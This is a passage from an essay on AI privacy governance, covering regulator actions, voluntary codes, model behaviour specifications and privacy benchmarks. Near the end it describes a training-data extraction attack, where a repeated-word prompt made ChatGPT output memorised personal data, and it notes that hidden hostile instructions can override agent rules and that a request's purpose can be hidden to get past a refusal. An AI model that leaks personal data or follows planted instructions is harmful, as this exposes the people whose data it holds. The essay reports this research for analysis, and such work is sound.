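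If one of the ten companies had refused to cooperate, the ICO could have demanded documents, audited the company, ordered it to stop training on personal data, or fined it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO seems to have obtained the changes mainly through discussion, but the companies knew it had these powers. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the ICO's warning that it will intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm".

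Some of the changes are modest, including two described in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Anthropic's privacy policy for people who don't use its products now explains the different purposes for which the company processes personal data while developing a model. Apple has said it will add details about its training data, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its own needs against people's rights. Someone whose old blog posts are in a training set can now find out more about why they are there, but neither change removes them.

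Better ways to object or have data deleted would matter more to her, provided the developers act on her request. The ICO's report also sets out its position on whether a model can contain personal data. If a model can, her rights may extend to it as well as the training set.

The ICO is also reporting on its own success, as companies do when they score themselves on their commitments. Part of that success is promises from companies, whose progress the ICO says it is monitoring. A promise to a regulator is still worth more than one to the public, because the ICO can ask for proof and investigate if the proof is poor.

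The ICO admits, however, that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. It could hardly apply the law strictly to everything a model has memorised without stopping much AI development. It will probably be patient with developers, or the government may change the law to suit them.

### What Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft changed

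The ICO's earlier interventions are easier to assess because each concerned a particular product. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram data after the ICO asked it to. The ICO (2024) reported that by September Meta had made it simpler for users to object, given them longer to do so, and decided to go ahead. Replying for the ICO to a complaint from the campaign group Open Rights Group, O'Callaghan (2024) stressed that the regulator had not approved the training and that Meta remained responsible for obeying the law.

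LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, suspended similar training in the UK in September 2024 and resumed its plans a year later. By then, according to the ICO's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), it had improved its explanations, made opting out simpler and given users more time to do it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises LinkedIn for the EU, negotiated over much the same plan and obtained more. The DPC (2025) reports that LinkedIn reduced the kinds of personal data it would use and the period from which it would take them. LinkedIn also improved its measures for keeping under-18s' data out of training and added filters against sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions. Within five months of starting, it had to send the regulator a report on how well its safeguards were working. The changes put data minimisation into practice, and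 the regulator that obtained them could have imposed heavy penalties. But the DPC didn't approve the training either, saying only that no further intervention was necessary at that point.

Neither regulator made the companies get opt-in consent. Facebook and LinkedIn trained AI on the data of users who did nothing, whereas Anthropic voluntarily left out such users' conversations until September 2025. Until then, on the most important choice, the default, Anthropic's unenforced promise protected people better than the two regulators did.

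In October 2024, delli Santi (2024) complained on behalf of Open Rights Group, in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, that the ICO was much softer than its European counterparts, although the UK and the EU had the same rules. Meta had resumed its plans in the UK but not in the EU. He adds that pressure from EU regulators had led Meta to pause them, which leaves the ICO with less credit for the pause. The Irish regulator had also taken the social media platform X to court, and X agreed to suspend its use of EU data for AI training.

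The gap he described later narrowed, mostly because EU users lost protection. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on EU users' public posts, and Meta began a few days later. LinkedIn followed in November. Stricter regulators delayed Meta's training by several months and LinkedIn's by about a year, and won some real safeguards, but they didn't stop either company.

In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO also claims credit for changes at Microsoft. The product was probably Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots. The ICO made enquiries soon after Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and within weeks Microsoft made the feature opt-in and strengthened its encryption. But security researchers were publicly criticising Recall at the same time. ITPro's *Microsoft backtracks on Windows Recall feature amid industry outcry*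 attributes the changes to that criticism, so Microsoft might have made them without the ICO's involvement.

The ICO says its work will benefit the estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI, but most of them may never notice a longer objection window.

### American websites in 1998 and 2000

The closest historical test of voluntary privacy promises took place on the early web. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had spent several years encouraging websites to regulate themselves. In March 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 sites to see how well they were doing so.

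More than 85% of the sites collected personal information. In the random sample of commercial sites, 14% said anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The FTC told Congress that self-regulation had fallen far short. It asked for a law to protect children's data, and Congress passed one that October. The FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself on adults' data.

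A university survey the following year found that about two-thirds of commercial sites now posted some kind of privacy statement. In July 1999 the FTC cited the industry's progress and told Congress that a general law was not appropriate "at this time". This is some of the best evidence for the claim that codes delay legislation, although Congress might not have acted anyway.

In February 2000 the FTC surveyed the web again, using a random sample of 335 sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. It checked for four fair information practices: telling people what data the site collects, giving them a choice about how it is used, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure.

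| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy statement | 88% | 100% |
| Met all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |

(The second row covers only sites that collected personally identifying information, which nearly all of them did.)

Almost every site published something about privacy, but only a fifth of the random sample covered the basics. Even that figure is generous, because a site could pass by partly meeting each practice, and the surveyors read what sites had posted without checking what they did with the data. The rise from 14% to 88% also exaggerates the industry's progress, because the 2000 sample excluded sites with few visitors, which were probably less likely to have a policy.

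The sites weren't acting entirely voluntarily, either, since the FTC had made clear that it might ask for a law. The threat seems to have been enough to make companies write policies, but it was much less effective at making them give people access to their data or a choice about its use, which cost more.

In May 2000, the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress to require consumer websites to follow all four practices and to let an agency write detailed rules. Congress never passed such a law. In 2001, the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for one and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously.

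### When breaking a promise is illegal

The existing law Muris had in mind bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect her choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A company may therefore be free to say nothing about a practice, but it can be liable for breaking a promise it has published. In 1998 the FTC applied this rule to a website's privacy promises for the first time, in a case against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages.

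The rule can also apply to industry codes. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, in breach of an earlier settlement. One of the FTC's complaints was that Google had told the public it belonged to an advertising group and followed the group's own voluntary code, which required members to disclose how they collect and use data.

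The clearest AI case concerns Everalbum, a Californian company whose Ever app stored people's photos. In 2017 it introduced a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. For most users, face recognition was on by default until April 2019, and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them.

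From May 2018, Everalbum asked permission from users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, all of which had laws on biometric data. Everyone else got the default setting for almost a year. This is close to a real-life experiment on enforcement, because the company, the app and the promise were the same and the main difference was the law. The company was evidently able to ask permission, and it did so first where not asking might be expensive.

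In January 2021 the company agreed to a settlement that required it to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every face recognition model it had developed with Ever users' photos. Deleting a whole model avoids the difficulty of removing individual people's data from it, and takes away what the company gained by breaking its promise. Commissioner Rohit Chopra noted that in earlier cases the FTC had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

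Everalbum paid no fine, since the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception. The deletion also hurt the company less than it might have, because it had already closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and, by its own account, released a newer model that did not use the photos. A developer whose only model had cost a billion dollars to train would have much more to fear from such an order.

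Liability for deception also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, the kind that critics of ethics codes complain about. One careless engineer could make a specific opt-in promise false, but a court is unlikely to find "we respect your privacy" untrue. Everalbum would have been harder to prosecute if it had promised less.

A company can also withdraw a specific promise, as Anthropic did. But the FTC warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting illegally if it quietly changes its terms to train AI on data it collected under a stricter promise. A company that announces the change and applies it only to new data faces much less legal risk. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when no promise was broken, but it has to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. That is hard to show for one person's messages in a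 very large training set.

### What the GDPR has changed

European data protection law applies whether or not a company promises to follow it, so researchers can test more directly whether it changed practice. For *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing an estimated 26% less data than they would have without it, and doing about 15% less computing.

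No study of AI ethics codes seems to have found anything comparable. The figures cover all data, though, and a company that deletes a quarter of its files may still keep the most intrusive ones. They don't show how much fear of penalties contributed, because the GDPR also gave companies clearer duties and a reason to find out what data they held.

The effect on data sharing was shorter-lived. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertisers and analytics firms, that each site let collect visitor data. The number fell by about 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but was back to its earlier level by the end of the year. The first large fine on a technology company, €50 million for Google in France, came only in January 2019. Websites may have prepared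 for strict enforcement and relaxed when they didn't see any, although some of the returning firms may also have found ways to comply.

During the initial fall, websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep big ones, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. Google did relatively well. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of these apps presumably made their money from data they shouldn't have collected, and their loss would be the law working as intended, but others would have been useful and harmless.

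Strict rules may therefore give large AI developers, who can afford lawyers, an advantage over smaller rivals. But delli Santi argues that weak enforcement also helps large developers, because a company like Meta can train on its own users' posts while a newcomer has no users and must buy data. Both effects are plausible, and the larger one probably depends on the rule. A requirement to write long risk assessments is hardest on small companies, while a requirement to get consent before reusing data could burden Meta more than a start-up with no old data to reuse.

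### Slow penalties and looser rules

Italy's case against OpenAI shows that a regulator can act quickly and still fail to secure a lasting penalty. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with a fuller explanation of how it used data, a form for objecting to the use of data for training, and an age check.

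The fine took much longer. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026. The authority's only lasting success came from the first month, when OpenAI faced being shut out of the Italian market until it made changes.

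The ICO has had similar trouble with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition service from billions of pictures it found online. The ICO counts its action against Clearview among its achievements. It fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the following year, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely sided with the ICO in October 2025, but the dispute still wasn't over. More than three years had passed since the fine, enough time for a developer to train several generations of models.

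Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* attributes the lack of enforcement more to the regulator's reluctance to use its powers than to the courts. Delli Santi suggests the ICO is reluctant because companies can challenge its penalties, while the public has no good way to challenge its failure to act. An official therefore risks little by avoiding a fight with a rich company. The ICO is also under pressure to support economic growth. In January 2026 ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation".

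European rules are also becoming more accommodating to AI. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators agreed that developers could rely on legitimate interest to train models in some cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR. The proposal would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out and removing it would take disproportionate effort. In return, people would have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI, whereas the existing GDPR let a company refuse an objection if it had compelling reasons.

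The most disputed part of the proposal was a narrower definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to an AI developer, the developer could then treat the records as outside the GDPR. In February 2026 the EU's data protection regulators urged legislators to reject this change. That July, the EU relaxed the AI Act by postponing most duties for high-risk systems.

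Loosening the law leaves more decisions about personal data to companies, which makes voluntary principles more important. But a company that lobbied for the change is unlikely to keep following the stricter rule voluntarily.

### Whether codes help regulators

A code can help a regulator by spelling out what a general law requires in a particular setting. The best evidence comes from the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which Parliament required the ICO to write. The code sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. One standard is to keep location tracking off by default. Breaking a standard is not in itself illegal, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law.

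Companies had to meet the code's standards from September 2021. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. They announced 42 of these in 2021, more than in any other year. This fits the idea that a specific code backed by a regulator can work within about a year. However, the companies also faced bad publicity and new laws elsewhere, so the code can't be credited with all 42 changes. Wood's past role as a deputy commissioner at the ICO is another reason for caution.

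The ICO must now write a similar code for AI and automated decisions (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code could settle questions that ethics codes leave open, such as how long a developer may keep chat logs for training. The ICO plans to work on it in 2026/27 (ICO, 2026).

Voluntary ethics codes seem to help the ICO less than they help US regulators. The ICO asks developers to identify a lawful basis for training, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Data protection law already requires all of this, so the ICO can ask for it whether or not a company has published a code. In the United States, which has no general privacy law, a company's own promise may be the only thing a regulator can enforce. Codes are therefore most useful to regulators where the law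 is weakest, and only if they contain promises specific enough for a regulator to show that a company broke them.

Regulators also use voluntary arrangements when a product is new. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* describes two recent examples. In late November 2026, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO for Muse, its AI agent. On 2 December, the ICO announced that OpenAI had done the same for its "dots" assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar. Neither the companies nor the ICO have said publicly what the companies will report or how often. The schemes resemble the White House pledges in that respect, but the ICO can still investigate, fine or stop either company under data protection law if it is concerned by what it learns.

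## Whether privacy principles can be built into AI models and agents

An assistant that can read a user's email and calendar handles personal data, usually without anyone at the developer watching. If it drafts a message to the user's colleagues, the software determines whether the message mentions the user's hospital appointment. Some developers therefore write privacy principles for the software as well as for their staff. This could avoid several obstacles that stop engineers from acting on principles, because a model doesn't risk missing a promotion and can apply a rule at any hour, even just before a launch.

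Companies that make AI models build principles into them by writing documents about how a model should behave and using those documents in its training. Programmers do something similar with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, by giving them text files of instructions for working on a project.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two best-known behaviour documents are Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec. Like an ethics code, each is voluntary and public, and the company can rewrite it at any time. The difference is that the company also trains its models on the document's contents. In a typical method, people or another model write sample conversations and grade possible answers against the document. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic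 uses its constitution to help construct training data in this way.

Training of this kind produces a tendency, which protects privacy less reliably than a control. The imagined chatbot company's program for checking consent would give the same result every time, but a trained model may keep a secret in most conversations and reveal it in others. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. InfoQ notes a similar caveat about Claude, and Anthropic says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

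The constitution treats privacy mainly as a value to weigh against others. When a request might do harm, Claude is supposed to consider privacy and freedom from undue surveillance alongside access to information, creative work, people's autonomy and several other values, in no fixed order. The constitution also sets a firmer rule for businesses that build products on Claude. They can restrict what Claude does for their users, but they can't make it help with illegal acts against those users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations. A shop's chatbot should therefore refuse to trick customers into giving up data that the law protects. Because the rule depends on what is illegal, it gives people less protection where privacy law is weak.

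OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions to its models by authority. Nobody can override "root" rules. The next level contains rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that give way to context. The force of a privacy rule therefore depends on its rank as well as its wording. In the 2025 version, OpenAI listed "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" among its red lines and ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance. Both red lines appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, while the instructions to the model are more concrete. For example, the model may give out a public official's office number but should decline to give a personal one.

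On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation but not privacy (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. But when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because OpenAI also reduced the emphasis on physical harm.

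The larger change for privacy is a new section called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) highlights its requirement of "contextual integrity", a term the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced for the idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. When she later asks for a draft to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

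This is close to purpose limitation, applied to what the model writes. Other rules in the section also resemble data protection principles. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It must not claim that something has been deleted unless the deletion is confirmed. If a user asks how the model used her context, it should answer fully and accurately.

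Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. For privacy, OpenAI's approach has the advantage that outsiders can test a specific rule. Anthropic's approach may cope better with unforeseen cases, which matters if no set of rules can cover them all. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to this criticism, since hardly anyone would want the draft to mention it. A harder case would be a request to help the same user get out of a work trip, where her pregnancy may be her best argument but is also a secret. Under OpenAI's guidance, the model should state its assumption or ask when the matter is sensitive, though an assistant that asks too often is not very useful.

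### Whether models keep information in its setting

Researchers had been testing models for contextual integrity well before OpenAI adopted the term. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested models in increasingly realistic situations. In the most realistic, the model had to write up a meeting for readers, some of whom should not learn everything discussed. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57% of the time, in contexts where people would not have.

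*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behavior in practice. The researchers asked models whether it was acceptable to share a piece of information in a given situation. They then had the models act as assistants in the same situation, with access to material such as emails and notes, and write a message. The models did much better on the questions than on the messages. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama-3-70B in about 39%. Developers, too, can agree with a privacy principle and then not act on it, though for different reasons.

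Assistants with long memories create a further problem, because they have many chances to leak the same fact. For *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each, and set tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate to share. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have kept back. The violation rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs.

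Small error rates therefore add up. If an assistant reveals a secret in one message out of every 500, it will more likely than not have done so by the 350th message, and a single leak is enough for the user's colleagues to learn the secret. Asking the models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Models that leaked less were often less useful.

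Training can help, however. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used only about 700 invented examples to train models to reason about what a task required them to disclose. The models then made fewer inappropriate disclosures and still did their tasks. They also improved on the PrivacyLens test, which was not part of their training. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any study of ethics codes for people has produced, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the training, which they can't do with a company and its code.

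These results don't show how well the newest models behave. The tests used invented users and secrets, and models from 2023 to 2025 that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. People also disagree about what is appropriate to share, so part of each score depends on whose judgement the researchers used. No test of OpenAI's October 2026 rules seems to have appeared by early December. Cornelißen suggests that teams check by asking the model why it personalised an answer. This takes little effort but is not very reliable, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it produced the answer. A team would learn more by planting an invented secret in the model's memory and searching a few hundred drafts for it.

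### What programmers tell coding agents

Instructions for coding agents are a more direct way to turn principles into software, because any programmer can write them without training a model. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of their ethical content, covers 40,079 configuration files in 8,893 repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About half were context files, which an agent reads as general guidance for the whole project. Others were "skills", which explain how to do a particular kind of task, or definitions of subagents, to which the main agent delegates work. A few were settings or "hooks", scripts that run automatically at certain points and can block an action.

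The researchers defined ethical content using the eight principles that the Australian government published in 2019. They split the files into 229,816 sections and had two language models label each one, counting a file if either model found a match. They also checked samples by hand. By this measure, 39.4% of the files contained at least one ethics-related statement, and 61.5% of the repositories had at least one such file. The labelling missed some statements and wrongly flagged others. Adjusting for the error rates that Gao and colleagues report would lower the share of files to about 38%.

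Privacy and security appeared in 15.1% of the files, or about 6,000. Only accountability and transparency were more common. Subagent definitions mentioned privacy and security most often, at 27%.

The Australian principle covers both privacy rights and data security. To see how it was handled in practice, Gao and colleagues closely examined 95 of the privacy and security files. They sorted the instructions into four categories, and a file could fall into more than one.

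| What the instructions concern | Share of the 95 files |
|---|---|
| Protecting sensitive data | 62% |
| Checking untrusted input and outside code | 35% |
| Building security into the workflow | 26% |
| Limiting access and privileges | 23% |

Even the top category is narrower than its name suggests, because most of its instructions concern passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The agent must keep these out of published code, logs and error messages. One skill lets the agent use a private key only inside a command, so the key never appears in the conversation record. Another file forbids secrets even in code comments, because programmers have often published real ones there.

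These are sensible rules, and they answer the complaint that principles are too vague to act on. An agent can follow "never put a password in a log" without having to interpret a broader principle. But the rules leave out most of what the privacy principle covers. Privacy rights belong to the people whose data a project holds, and protecting a password, which usually belongs to the project, helps those people only indirectly, because someone who steals a database password can read everyone's records. None of the four categories concerns whether the project should have collected those records, how long it may keep them or whether it may reuse them for something else. Consent does appear elsewhere in the study, under human-centred values, where some files require an agent to get permission before featuring people's content or enrolling them in a programme.

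Fairness narrowed similarly. In 93 files on fairness, Gao and colleagues found instructions about translation and access for disabled users, but none about discrimination. Across all eight principles, 57% of the samples mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20% mentioned end users or society. Developers seem to keep the parts of a principle that they can state as a concrete requirement and that affect the project directly. For example, a leaked key can cause problems the same day, while an unnecessary birth date in a database may never affect the programmer.

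The choice of projects may explain some of this. All of them were public, and many public projects are components for other software and never hold customer data. A library for drawing charts, for example, doesn't need a limit on how long chat logs are kept. Companies' private files might contain either more or less about personal data.

The study also doesn't show that ethics codes caused any of these instructions. Gao and colleagues matched the content of the files to the Australian principles and did not ask programmers why they wrote them. The instructions can fairly be called ethics-related, but many may just be good engineering, and they would probably exist without ethics codes. Programmers were keeping passwords out of published code long before anyone wrote an AI ethics code.

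The researchers also did not test whether agents follow the instructions. Almost all the instructions are ordinary prose, which an agent reads together with the code and any other text it is working on, so a hostile instruction hidden in that text can override them. Gao and colleagues suggest adding firmer controls, such as a permission setting that stops the agent from opening the file where a project keeps its passwords, or a hook that scans every change for secrets before the agent saves it. They did not test these controls either, and few projects in their sample seem to use them for this purpose. Hooks, settings and connections to outside tools make up only about 2% of the files with privacy and security content, although the labelling may have missed some rules written as code.

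A project could give its agents much broader privacy rules. For example, it could forbid them to add a field for personal data unless the field serves a purpose on an approved list, and a hook could block any change that breaks this rule. The product would then collect less personal data. This would also avoid late privacy reviews, because the check would run while the agent was writing the code. But the rule depends on someone in charge of the project, who has to want it and can delete it.

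### The model's conduct and its maker's

Even if OpenAI's model follows the new guidance perfectly and never mentions the user's pregnancy to her colleagues, the company still has the conversation in which she disclosed it, and may train its next model on that conversation unless she has opted out. The guidance governs what the model passes on to other people and doesn't cover what the company does with the data it receives, even though training on a private conversation also takes information out of the context in which she shared it.

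The behaviour documents are not meant to cover training data. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic explains how it trains Claude in a separate notice, and refers registered users to its privacy policy for how it collects and uses their information. This division is reasonable, since a model doesn't choose its own training data. But it means that a strong privacy rule for a model is not evidence that its maker collects less data. For example, when Anthropic dropped its opt-in promise in 2025, Claude could have kept handling private information just as carefully as before.

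A model that does not normally reveal personal data can also still contain it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to output passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. OpenAI had trained the model to behave like a helpful assistant, which made memorised text harder to reach but did not remove it. OpenAI has since acted against this trick. Leaving the contact details out of the training set would have been more reliable, and only the company could do that.

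Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec a model should flag disagreements with decisions, but it must also support human oversight and accept correction. It can therefore object to its developer's plan for using people's data but can't block it. This limit has a good safety rationale, because a model that overruled its developers whenever it disagreed with them would be dangerous. The model also isn't an outside check on the company's promises, because the company writes its rules, trains it and can retrain it.

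Coding agents are a partial exception, because they increasingly write the software that collects data. If a manager asked Claude to build the employee-tracking app that one engineer resigned over, the constitution would require Claude to weigh the employees' privacy against the request, and to refuse if the tracking were an illegal act against the app's users. If the tracking were legal, Claude's response would be harder to predict. The manager could also try another company's agent, or leave out the app's purpose and ask only for a program that records a phone's location every five minutes.
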